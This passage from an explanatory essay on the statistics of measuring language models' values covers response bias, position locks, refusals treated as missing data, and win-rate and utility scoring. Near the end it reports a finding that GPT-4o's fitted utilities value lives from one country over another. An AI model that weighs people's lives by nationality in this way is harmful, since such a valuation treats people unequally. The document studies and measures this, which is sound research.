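The 81–90% describes differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's answers. If all 56 models were equally and strongly agreeable, bias would account for all the variation in their agreeableness scores, but the agreeableness would still be real. In fact, the models mostly scored near the midpoint of each trait. The result shows that anyone who ranks models by their scores on a test with mostly forward items is largely ranking their biases.

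Response bias can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Analysts usually check whether items measure one thing by how strongly the answers correlate across respondents. Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between the models' answers fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability coefficient with a maximum of 1, reached 0.85 to 0.96. Most psychologists would accept a scale with these figures. On balanced instruments, the average correlation dropped to about zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task.

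The formula for a single answer explains why. After recoding, two items keyed the same way have a covariance of σθ² + σb², and two items keyed in opposite ways have a covariance of σθ² − σb². With many items and a share p of them reversed, the average over all pairs is

σθ² + (1 − 2p)² σb².

The bias adds as much to apparent consistency as an equally variable trait would when p is 0, but adds nothing when p is one half. Models whose consistency nearly vanishes when p is one half must therefore differ little in the trait, at least as these instruments measure it.

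Several checks support the main result. Five models gave the same number for every personality item, and without them the forward-reverse correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74. Meyer and colleagues also varied whether the model could see earlier items, how they read off its answer and the order of the answer scale. In all ten conditions, the correlation between reversed items and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the personality correlations by at most 0.08, so trouble with negation does not explain the result. The bias was also upward in some models and downward in others, which a general tendency to agree with users would not produce.

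Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23 across the instruments that have both kinds of item, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human. The human figure is a demanding standard because averaging over thousands of people cancels much of their individual bias. The proprietary models were no more biased than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

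The study covers personality and risk, so its percentages do not apply to value profiles. Many of the items ("I like to go to parties") make little sense for a system without a body, and Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the models lack stable dispositions or the tests are wrong for them. They ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer, so a slight leaning toward one label can turn into the same choice every time. They doubt, however, that random sampling would change the result much. The study also included only ten proprietary models, too few for firm conclusions about that group. In one of the lottery tasks, the position of the options coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a different attitude to losses could be mistaken for a label preference.

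There is also evidence that models differ in ways that response bias cannot explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral a word is. They split the variation in the ratings into what the models share about each word, each model's overall tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. The distinctive ratings accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% depending on the scale. A model's distinctive ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own distinctive ratings on the other scales than from those of other models.

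So models have stable differences that depend on content, at least in how they rate single words. But morality ratings also showed a large overall tendency to rate high or low. The models did not also rate morality on a reversed scale, so a low overall tendency could mean either that a model tends to choose small numbers or that it judges harshly.

### How counterbalancing can hide a habit

With counterbalancing, the indifferent model that answers B in 70% of dilemmas scores 50% on honesty, which is correct. But a model that strongly prefers honesty could also score 50% if the way it was asked led it to answer B every time, regardless of the options.

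Won, Jang and Kim (2026) studied this problem in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, using 18 dilemmas and nine models from five companies. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as loyalty and fairness, or candour and care. Each model had to reply with a single letter and answered every dilemma 40 times, 20 times in each option order. They recorded P, the share of the 40 answers in which the model chose a designated one of the two values.

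On one dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws in each order of the options. The value it chose changed when the options were swapped, so P was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model evenly divided between the two options. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped, and its P was 0.93. Won and colleagues call Opus's pattern a position lock, meaning that the model gives the same letter in both orders.

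A lock on one answer letter matters most for measures of how firmly a model commits to its choices. The study's measure is 2 × |P − 0.5|, averaged over the dilemmas, which is 1 if a model always chooses the same value on each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95, Sonnet 5 scored 0.48, Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06. DeepSeek answered B in 95% of all draws, and its majority letter was the same in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, so its low score does not show that it has almost no value preferences.

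Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the commitment score correlated at −0.986. Much of this follows from the definitions. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the commitment score, so the score can hardly exceed the share of dilemmas that are not locked. Opus had 11 locked dilemmas out of 18, so its score could be at most about 7/18, or 0.39. It scored 0.34. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the correlation as a test of anything.

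Some apparent locks also occur by chance. A model that chose at random on every draw would have the same majority letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas, or six of 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that, but Sonnet's nine are not clearly above it, so Sonnet may have been partly indifferent rather than locked.

The researchers then asked the same questions through different routes. Opus and Sonnet had originally answered through Anthropic's subscription command-line client. The other two conditions used the provider's programming interface (API) directly, and the API with reasoning switched on. The table gives the commitment score in each condition, with the number of locked dilemmas in brackets.

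| Model | Original client | API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11 of 18) | 0.66 (7 of 18) | 0.64 (4 of 18) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9 of 18) | 0.79 (5 of 18) | 0.67 (3 of 18) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18 of 18) | no answers | 0.63 (4 of 18) |

DeepSeek has no middle value because it returns nothing when it has no room to reason, and the original client gave it very little room. Opus refused about a tenth of the API draws, and the score excludes those refusals. The low scores in the left-hand column do not show that these models lack preferences, since the same models chose much more firmly when asked another way. Won and colleagues avoid calling the right-hand column the models' true values.

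The reasons for the change are less clear. In several places the paper attributes it to suppressed reasoning, which fits DeepSeek well. But for Opus and Sonnet, the commitment score rose when the researchers switched from the client to the API, even though reasoning was off in both. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus used it on only 18% of draws. A later model, Opus 5, locked at most one of the 18 dilemmas in English at every effort setting, including the two lowest, where it never reasoned. The client's hidden instructions may matter more. When the researchers added typical AI agent instructions to the API requests, P moved by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet.

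Whatever the cause, the route used to reach a model can distort comparisons between companies. The study originally used different clients for most companies' models, so a difference between two companies' models might partly come from the clients.

Full locking cannot produce a clear disagreement in direction, because a locked model stays near 50%. If one model chooses fairness in 80% of draws and another in 20%, neither can be fully locked. Won and colleagues counted a disagreement only if the two models were on opposite sides of 50% and each was more than 10 percentage points away from it. By this rule, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas. Opus and Sonnet were on opposite sides on seven, but only two of those met the rule. Raising the margin to 16 points reduced the total over all 36 pairs of models from 136 disagreements to 113, so the finding does not depend much on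 the exact cut-off.

These disagreements still depend on the conditions of the test. The dilemmas were in Korean, and when the researchers translated them into English, each of the eight models other than DeepSeek changed sides on two to six of the 18. GPT-5.5 changed sides on five, fewer than the ten on which it disagreed with Grok-3. But two models that disagree on only three or four dilemmas may differ less from each other than either model's Korean answers differ from its own English ones.

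### What balanced items remove, hide and leave

A small model of the answering process shows what counterbalancing does to a partial lock. Suppose that in a share λ of draws a model ignores the options and answers B, and that in the rest it chooses honesty with probability h. When the honest option is A, the model chooses it with probability (1 − λ)h. When the honest option is B, the probability is (1 − λ)h + λ. The counterbalanced score is the average of the two:

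(1 − λ)h + λ/2.

If a model picks B regardless of content 60% of the time (λ = 0.6) and otherwise chooses honesty 90% of the time (h = 0.9), it chooses honesty 36% of the time when honesty is labelled A and 96% when it is labelled B, for an average of 66%. Counterbalancing removes the advantage of whichever value is labelled B, but it also pulls the score toward 50%, so the model seems to favour honesty only mildly. If λ is 1, the average is 50% whatever the model prefers.

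An analyst can see the difference by keeping the two orders separate. The gap between 96% and 36% is λ = 0.6, and dividing 36% by the remaining 40% of draws gives h = 0.9. This assumes that the model ignores the options equally often on all kinds of dilemma. It could easily ignore them more often on close calls, where it has no strong preference to override the habit.

For the same reason, dropping the locked dilemmas does not correct the score. Opus had a commitment score of 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its letter followed the content, but its preferences may have been strongest on those seven. Keeping only them is response-dependent selection, and Won and colleagues warn against substituting the result for the full score. They recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas next to every commitment score and comparing that share with the one expected by chance.

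Models may misread reverse-keyed items. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for human survey respondents, found that several models' apparent tendency to agree came almost entirely from these items. On the forward items, their averages were close to people's. A constant bias b would have shifted the averages on both kinds of item. Suppose a respondent with a trait of 4 averages the correct 4 on forward items, but 3 instead of 2 on reverse items because it misreads some of them. The formulas then give a trait of 3.5 and a bias of 0.5, so the balanced test understates the trait and indicates a general habit of agreeing that the forward items do not show. Swapping the order of two options avoids this error because it does not change their wording.

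Balancing the options also does little to remove the effect of how the instructions are worded. Two opposite option orders can cancel each other's effects, but prompt wordings don't come in opposite pairs. Shen and colleagues put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to open models in three prompt styles. One was a plain instruction, one began the model's reply for it with "Certainly! I would select option", and one first gave an unrelated example about which animal lives in the water. When the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters, changing the style changed the answer on 14% of questions for the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and on 60% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

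They then used every rotation of the options to estimate each model's preference for particular letters, and corrected for it. The rates fell to 12% and 27%, and ten of the 13 models they corrected still changed their answer on more than a fifth of the questions. Label preferences therefore caused much of the instability in some models but not all of it. Reversing the order of the options, or replacing the letters with digits, also altered answers, even after averaging over the three prompt styles. Scoring the full text of each option instead of only its letter gave the most stable results overall. The rates are probably lower today, because the models tested had at most 72 billion parameters and are well behind current ones, and the larger models tested were steadier. The conclusion that correcting for labels does not correct for prompts doesn't depend on the exact rates.

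Balancing the order of the options also does not remove habits that depend on what the options mean. A model might always pick the more cautious action, or the one that sounds more socially acceptable. It would pick the same action in both orders, so it would show no position lock. If kindness is the cautious choice in most of the dilemmas, as it is when honesty means telling a friend that a chapter is dull, the model will appear to value kindness. Detecting this habit requires scenarios in which the honest option is the cautious one, such as declining to vouch for a colleague's figures that one has not checked.

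## Refusals and other answers that are not recorded

Swapping the options or rewording an item can only correct the answers a model gives, and in many tests some answers are missing. A model may refuse to choose, reply that neither option is right, or choose in a form that the scoring program cannot read. The provider's safety filter may block the question or the reply. If a second model does the scoring, it may refuse to score the answer. Analysts sometimes drop a whole model because it answers too rarely.

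Most scoring methods compute the profile from the recorded answers alone, as Won and colleagues did when Claude Opus 4.8 refused some of their requests. This is harmless if the model would have chosen on the missing items much as it did on the rest, but there is often reason to doubt that it would have.

A refusal can express a value. A model that declines to judge the friend's dull chapter spares the friend's feelings, which is much of what the kind option would do. If the item is a request for a misleading advertisement, refusing to write it is the honest choice. On a political question, a refusal may reflect a preference for staying neutral, which neither option offers. Dropping such refusals discards evidence about which values the model prioritizes. But a refusal can also come from a filter that reacts to a single word, in which case it may have nothing to do with the model's values.

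### When missing answers bias a profile

Statisticians classify missing data by its cause. Answers are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the item or the answer, for example when a server times out on 5% of requests regardless of their content. The remaining answers are then a random sample of the full set, so the profile is noisier but not biased.

Answers are missing at random if the chance of losing one depends only on things the analyst has recorded, such as the item's topic. Despite the name, the losses can be very uneven. Suppose a test has 50 medical dilemmas and 50 office dilemmas, and a filter blocks 40 of the medical ones because they name drugs. The model would choose honesty in 40% of the medical dilemmas and 80% of the office ones, or 60% overall. In the recorded answers, the share is (4 + 40)/60 = 73%. The analyst can correct this by computing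 the share for each topic and giving the two topics equal weight, which gives 60%. The correction works only if the model would have chosen honesty as often in the blocked medical dilemmas as it did in the other ten.

Answers are missing not at random if, after accounting for all the recorded data, the chance that an answer is missing still depends on what it would have been. Suppose a model would choose honesty on 70 of 100 items and kindness on 30, but refuses to answer 15 of those 30 because the kind reply would be a lie. The measured honesty rate is then 70/85 = 82% instead of 70%. Weighting by topic may not correct this, because items on the same topic can differ in what the model would have answered.

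The same kind of event can belong to more than one of these types. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulate missing answers in capability tests and use safety refusals as an example of both data missing completely at random and data missing not at random. Both uses make sense, because a filter can misfire by chance or react to what the model was about to write, and the gap in the data is the same in either case.

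### Bounds on the true share

An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest possible shares without assuming anything about the missing answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items and favours honesty over kindness on 45 of them. The reported share for honesty is 45/60 = 75%. The share over all 100 items would be 45/100 = 45% if the model would have chosen kindness on all 40 unanswered items, and 85/100 = 85% if it would have chosen honesty on all 40. From the recorded answers alone, the share could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

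In general, if a model answers a share r of the items and favours the value in a share p of its answers, the bounds are

rp and rp + (1 − r).

The distance between the bounds is 1 − r, the share of missing answers, so a longer test with the same refusal rate has bounds that are just as wide. We can conclude that a model favours honesty on most items, whatever its missing answers would have been, only if rp exceeds one half. If p, the share of recorded answers that favour honesty, is 75%, the model would have to answer more than two thirds of the test.

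Wide bounds can still settle some comparisons. If a second model answers every item and chooses honesty on 90 of them, it is more honest on this test than the first model could be. If it chooses honesty on 60, either model could be more honest.

Recovering missing answers narrows the range. If the analyst rereads the raw replies and recovers 20 of the 40 missing choices, ten of them for honesty, the bounds become 55% and 75%. An assumption can also narrow the range. If the model would choose honesty no more often on the refused items than on the answered ones, the original upper bound falls from 85% to 75%. The analyst needs a reason for such an assumption, for instance that the refused items are those where the truth would hurt most. The bounds cover only these 100 items, so sampling noise and the selection of the items add uncertainty about the target population.

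All of this assumes that each refused item has an answer the model would have given. But the model may have no preference on those items. If the test forced it to pick, its choice might come from a habit of answering B or from the wording of the instructions, and would then change with a different set-up. We cannot tell from the bounds whether a preference exists. If none does, no single percentage is correct, and the accurate summary is that the model chose honesty on 45 items, kindness on 15 and neither on 40.

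### How refusals change with the set-up

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, over 1.35 million requests in all. In each dilemma, one course of action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it for the greater good. Some requests asked for a rating, some for a yes or no, and some for a letter that stood for yes or no. About 4.3% of the requests ended in a refusal, and the great majority of these involved two dilemmas, both veterinary. The table shows how often several models gave a usable answer to those two dilemmas.

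| Model and reasoning setting | Ratings | Yes or no | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8,000-token budget | 100% | 71% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5, off | 38% | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 46% | 35% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, off | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The most striking contrast is between the two Sonnet 4.6 rows. The table covers only half of the rating requests. Of all 480 in each setting, the model refused 471 to 479 with reasoning off or at low effort, and none with a fixed budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens. Huang collected the data for all three settings within the same few days, so the date does not explain the difference. Longer reasoning probably doesn't either, because with the fixed budget the model typically used only seven reasoning tokens per request across the study.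 At maximum effort it typically used 656 and still gave no usable rating on these two dilemmas, though those data are about two weeks newer.

Refusal rates can also change over time. Sonnet 4.6 began refusing the two dilemmas between one round of data collection and the next, although the model's name stayed the same. A refusal rate therefore applies only to a model with particular settings on a particular date. Huang classifies these as content refusals by the provider, so they may come from a filter around the model. If so, they would show little about the model's preferences.

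Huang left both dilemmas out of the main comparison for every model, so that all 23 combinations are compared on the same 18 dilemmas. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is also response-dependent selection, because the results describe only dilemmas that hardly any model refuses.

Answers can also be lost during scoring. In another part of the study, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classified them. The Anthropic judge refused to classify 294 answers, all on the veterinary dilemmas, so these would have been lost if it had been the only judge. The OpenAI judge classified 291 of the 294 (99%) as favouring the greater good, compared with 62% of all the answers it was given.

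Formatting can also make a scoring program miss some kinds of answers more often than others. With Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, the strict scoring program failed to read 2,400 of 6,912 yes-or-no answers. In 2,399 of these, the model had answered but put the answer in bold or italics with a full stop inside the markers. The program succeeded more often on dilemmas where the model had a stronger leaning (r = 0.50), so the readable answers overrepresented firm views. Including the recovered answers changed the estimated effect of maximum reasoning on the model's position preference only slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11.

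Dropping whole models is a cruder form of the same selection. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used daily queries from the 2024 US presidential campaign in which models predicted what share of voters would view each candidate favourably. It left out any model that refused or whose replies could not be turned into percentages. For Kamala Harris, this removed three language models and a Google search baseline. The exclusions for Donald Trump were the same except for Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to make predictions about Harris but not about Trump. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused the Harris question when it had no internet access, but with access it gave some of the least biased figures.

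All nine remaining models overestimated Harris's favourability compared with polls. Parikh and colleagues warn that the models they could include may be "a non-random subset" that is more willing to make confident forecasts. The nine still made these errors, but the finding covers only models that answer. Comparisons between the candidates also use slightly different sets of models. The study tested 2024 models' predictions of other people's opinions, so it did not measure the models' own values. A value study that drops uncooperative models would have the same selection problem, and probably a worse one if it measures caution.

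### Counting refusals and modelling them

The simplest remedy is to count refusal as a third answer and report all three shares, such as 45% honesty, 15% kindness and 40% refusal. This requires no assumption about hidden preferences, but it does assume that the 40% are all the same kind of response, so time-outs and unreadable replies need a separate category. Huang's judges, for instance, recorded "no clear commitment" separately from refusals on policy grounds.

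Reporting the shares of honesty, kindness and refusals does not settle which model is more honest. Suppose one model chooses honesty on 45% of items and kindness on 15%, and refuses the other 40%, while a second chooses honesty on 60% and kindness on 40%. The first model scores lower on honesty if refusals count against it (45% to 60%), but higher if only choices count (75% to 60%). An analyst can report both versions, but choosing between them requires deciding how to interpret a refusal.

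Adding a third option to the items changes the test, because a model may take it on items where it would otherwise have chosen one of the original two. The wording of the new option also matters. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, cite research on human respondents suggesting that middle options such as "maybe" are ambiguous, and argue that these are no substitute for an explicit option not to answer.

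Their own remedy is to model the willingness to answer separately from the answer. They collected free-text replies to 105 statements about US economic and social issues from six models: ChatGPT 3.5, the small open model Llama 3.2-1B, and a liberal and a conservative version of each that they fine-tuned. Another language model classified each reply as one of four grades of agreement or as "prefer not to answer".

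The first stage uses item response theory, which explains answers by an unobserved property of the respondent and properties of each item. In its standard form, the probability that a respondent avoids item i is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢ))).

Here θ is the respondent's general tendency to avoid such statements, βᵢ is the level of θ at which avoiding item i becomes as likely as answering it, and αᵢ is how strongly avoidance of the item depends on θ. The second stage places each model on a separate scale from left to right, using only the replies that express a view.

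The original models refused far more often than their liberal and conservative versions. The original ChatGPT avoided 92.55% of the statements, its liberal version 0.42% and its conservative version 1.66%. The original Llama avoided 55.02%, its liberal version 3.54% and its conservative version 12.56%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid taking sides, and that earlier studies that forced them to answer overstated their bias.

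The first stage supports the claim about avoidance, at least for these two models, which are now very old. The second stage is much weaker evidence that they are politically balanced. It estimates a new θ from the answered items alone, with no link to the first stage, so it assumes the refusals are ignorable, meaning that leaving them out of the model does not bias the estimate. On average, ChatGPT answered only about eight of the 105 statements per run. Without further assumptions, the bounds on its share of left-leaning answers are more than 92 percentage points apart. The fine-tuned versions can't supply the missing answers, because the training that made them answer also gave them their views. The paper describes the study as a pilot.

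The simulations by Qu and colleagues show what happens to this family of models when refusals are not ignorable. They generated right and wrong answers from 1,000 simulated models to 1,000 items and then deleted some of them. When they deleted answers completely at random, or deleted more of them toward the end of the lists of models and items, the estimates became less accurate as the missing share rose, but most of the methods performed about equally well. When they picked items at random and deleted every wrong answer to them, mirt, a standard package that Wachter and colleagues also used, returned no estimates, even when relatively few answers were missing.

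The likely reason is that every remaining answer to an affected item is right, so the data can't show how the answer depends on ability. Qu and colleagues' own method still ranked the simulated models well, presumably because the untouched items still separated strong models from weak ones. But scores can be wrong even when the ranking is right. If a values test lost every kind answer to some of its items, all the models would look more honest on those items, even if their order stayed the same. An analyst would notice if a package failed, but a plain percentage of the recorded answers would look normal.

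A joint model estimates nonresponse and choice together. In a simple version, the AI model answers an item if w + u > 0 and leans toward honesty if h + e > 0. Here w is its usual tendency to answer items of that kind, h is its usual leaning toward honesty on them, and u and e are the item's deviations from w and h. If u and e are uncorrelated, the refusals are ignorable once the analyst has accounted for the kind of item. If the correlation is positive, the AI model is more likely to answer items on which it leans toward honesty, so the recorded answers overstate its honesty.

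Legislators' unrecorded votes raise the same problem. In *No News Is News*, Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015) developed a joint model for legislators and found that it can improve considerably on methods that assume votes are missing at random. But they warn that the decision to model nonresponse has to rest on theory, because measures of model fit cannot settle it.

The example with 60 answers shows why. One statistical model might imply that the respondent would have chosen honesty on 30 of the 40 refused items, and another that it would have on only eight. Honesty would then be chosen on 75% of all 100 items under the first model and 53% under the second. Both models can reproduce the 45 honest choices, the 15 kind ones and the 40 refusals exactly. Theory about legislators can draw on what is known about why members miss votes, and theory about AI models would need something comparable,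 such as a published refusal policy or a known filter rule.

Better evidence would come from a setting that makes a model answer without changing what it chooses. The fixed reasoning budget for Sonnet 4.6 may come close, since it ended the refusals to rate the two veterinary dilemmas and hardly changed the model's ratings elsewhere. On the twelve dilemmas where the tested models lean least toward the greater good, Sonnet 4.6's scores with the budget and with reasoning off differ by at most 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its ratings of the veterinary dilemmas with the budget are therefore a reasonable guess at what it would give with reasoning off, provided that the budget affects those ratings as little as it does the others.

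## Scores made by counting or ranking choices

The simplest way to turn recorded choices into a profile is to count how often each value wins. More complex methods estimate a strength for each value, or for each outcome a model might prefer. The mix of items on the test affects all these scores, but some methods can correct for part of the effect.

### Win rates

A value's win rate is the share of its items on which the model chooses it. Suppose a model chooses value A over value B in 70% of the items that pair them, and A over C in 40%. On a test with 90 A–B items and 10 A–C items, the model chooses A 63 + 4 = 67 times out of 100, a win rate of 67%. With 10 A–B items and 90 A–C items, it chooses A 7 + 36 = 43 times, a win rate of 43%. A looks like a high priority on the first test and a low priority on the second, even though the model chooses it over B and over C at the same rates on both.

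An analyst can avoid this by averaging A's win rates against each opponent, which gives (70% + 40%)/2 = 55% for both tests. But equal weighting is itself a choice, and if A conflicts with B nine times as often as with C in the target population, 67% is the better figure. The average also depends on how the analyst divides up the opponents. If B is kindness, and the analyst splits it into kindness and compassion, and A beats each one 70% of the time, A's average rises to 60%.

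### Reddit dilemmas, pooled and by forum

*Growth First, Care Second?* averages win rates by opponent. The researchers took 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit and had GPT-4o name the value behind each option. They grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad ones: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in each dilemma, and about 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the options. For two values i and j, the pairwise win rate is

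Rᵢⱼ = (dilemmas in which the model chooses i over j) / (dilemmas that set i against j),

and a value's overall win rate is the average over its three opponents:

Rᵢ = (Rᵢⱼ + Rᵢₖ + Rᵢₗ) / 3.

Real posts are still a selected set, although they avoid the biases of a language model that invents dilemmas. People post about decisions they find hard and are willing to discuss in public. The researchers also left out r/Advice, a general forum in the dataset they used, because they wanted forums with a clear theme. Of the dilemmas they kept, 3,095 came from a women-focused forum, 1,760 from one on careers, 484 from one on friendship and 389 from a men-focused one.

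Averaging by opponent doesn't balance the forums, because each Rᵢⱼ pools all the dilemmas for that pair, and a forum that supplies more of them counts more in it. The table shows how far Growth's overall win rate exceeded Security's, in percentage points.

| Model | All forums | Women | Careers | Friendship | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 28.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 8.5 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 3.4 |
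| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3 | −1.8 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 6.3 |

In the pooled data, Growth's lead was statistically significant for all three models. But in the women-focused forum, which supplied more than half of the dilemmas, the two values were almost level. The careers forum was the only one where the lead was significant for every model. The pooled lead therefore depends heavily on how many career posts are in the corpus. Because the values are broad, dilemmas about very different conflicts, such as leaving a safe job and leaving a safe relationship, can also count toward the same Rᵢⱼ.

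The paper's main finding, that the models favour Growth over Benevolence, depends less on the mix of forums. Growth had the higher overall win rate for every model in every forum, significantly so in 11 of the 12 combinations. Reweighting these four forums is therefore unlikely to reverse the result, though it could change the size of the gap a lot. GPT-4o's gap was 7 points in the women-focused forum, 34 in the friendship forum and 12.5 in the pooled data.

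These gaps are differences in overall win rates, not head-to-head results. Growth's overall win rate includes its pairings with Security and Achievement, so Growth could lead Benevolence overall even if a model chose each equally often when the two were paired. The pairwise rate Rᵢⱼ is the right figure for a claim about a direct conflict.

### Bradley–Terry strengths

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. Applied to values, it gives each value i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

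P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

The odds that i beats j are exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), so they depend only on the difference in strength. The analyst picks the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the earlier example, A beats B with odds of 7 to 3, and C beats A with odds of 3 to 2. The fitted strengths put A 0.85 above B and 0.41 below C, whether the test has 90 A–B items and 10 A–C items or the other way round. Extra items on a pair make the estimate for that pair more precise but don't raise or lower A's strength. Although the test never paired B with C, the fitted model predicts that C would beat B with odds of 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time.

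This correction for unequal pair counts works fully only if the Bradley–Terry model is right. Suppose the analyst adds B–C items and C wins just half of them. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results, so the fitted strengths are a compromise, influenced more by pairs with more items. With 100 items for each pair, the model rates A and C equally strong. With 100 A–B items, 100 B–C items and 10 A–C items, it gives A a 65% chance of beating C, although A won only 40% of their direct contests. Comparing the fitted and observed rates for each pair would reveal the problem.

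Unrepresentative scenarios within a pair are harder to deal with, because the Bradley–Terry model treats all A–B items as repeats of the same contest. In the first section's example, the AI model chose honesty over kindness in 80% of situations but in only 44% of the selected items. Selection therefore lowered the odds for honesty from 4 to 0.8, and the fitted difference in strength from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 0.8 = −0.22, a drop of ln 5 = 1.61.

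If the writers put honesty at this disadvantage against every other value, the model will fit as well as before, but its estimate of honesty's strength will be 1.61 too low. An analyst who knows which feature of the scenarios causes the problem, such as how much the truth would hurt, can add it to the model as a variable, provided the test includes enough scenarios of each kind.

### Utilities for 500 outcomes

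A similar method can rank specific outcomes instead of broad values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a Thurstonian model to rank 500 outcomes for each of 23 language models. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question described two outcomes and asked which one the language model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. The researchers asked each question ten times in each order and recorded how often the language model chose each outcome, so a language model that always answers A, or always answers B, counts as indifferent between the two.

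The Thurstonian model assumes that the utility of an outcome o varies from one answer to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and the two variances add up to 1, the respondent prefers x 84% of the time. If the variances add up to 4, the figure is only 69%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one lets some outcomes produce less consistent choices than others.

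Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them, about 7%, to fit the utilities. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice. In each round after that, they fitted the utilities and added up to 500 new pairs, favouring pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. They found that this gave more accurate utilities than choosing the same number of pairs at random.

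Choosing new pairs based on earlier answers is response-dependent selection, and it would badly distort a simple win rate. Outcomes near the top of the ranking would mostly face others near the top, and outcomes near the bottom would mostly face others near the bottom, so both would win about half the time. The fitted utilities are much safer. The choice of new pairs depends only on answers already in the data, so the selection is ignorable if the Thurstonian model is right.

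To test the fit, the researchers used the utilities to predict choices on randomly selected pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions for GPT-4o were right for 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices among these outcomes roughly follow a single ranking. Accuracy tended to be higher for more capable models.

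A good fit on the test pairs is not evidence that the 500 outcomes represent any wider population. The pairs were sampled randomly, but the outcomes in them all came from a list the researchers had curated. If the researchers had left out every outcome about AI rights, the fit might have been just as good, but there would have been no utilities for those outcomes.

The accuracy also depends on how much the outcomes differ in appeal. Almost any sensible ranking will correctly predict a preference for a kayak over an asteroid impact. With 500 outcomes of similar appeal, predictions would be less accurate, and the same language model would seem less coherent. Comparing the model with a random respondent does not control for this, because the random respondent scores about 50% on any list.

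The researchers also varied the language of the prompts, their spelling and punctuation, the phrasing of the question and the labels of the options. The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes, so the wording of the questions matters little for these two models. However, these checks did not vary the set of outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. To calculate this rate, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of different numbers of lives, N, from each country. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so small errors in the utilities can change it considerably. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an error of 0.35 in b₁ − b₂ would double the rate. Such a result is therefore more reliable as evidence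 of which country's lives the model values more than as an estimate of how much more.

Comparing utilities between language models also requires assuming that the models have similar beliefs about the state of the world. The prompts describe outcomes as observations about the world but do not specify what else is true. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may give "cancer has been cured" a low utility, even if it gives curing disease as much weight as other models do. They report little distortion of this kind in practice.

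### Scores with a fixed total

In the Reddit study, every win for one value is a loss for another, so Rᵢⱼ and Rⱼᵢ add up to 1 for each of the six pairs. The four overall win rates therefore always add up to 6/3 = 2. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative. They show how a respondent ranks values against one another, but not how much weight it gives to any of them.

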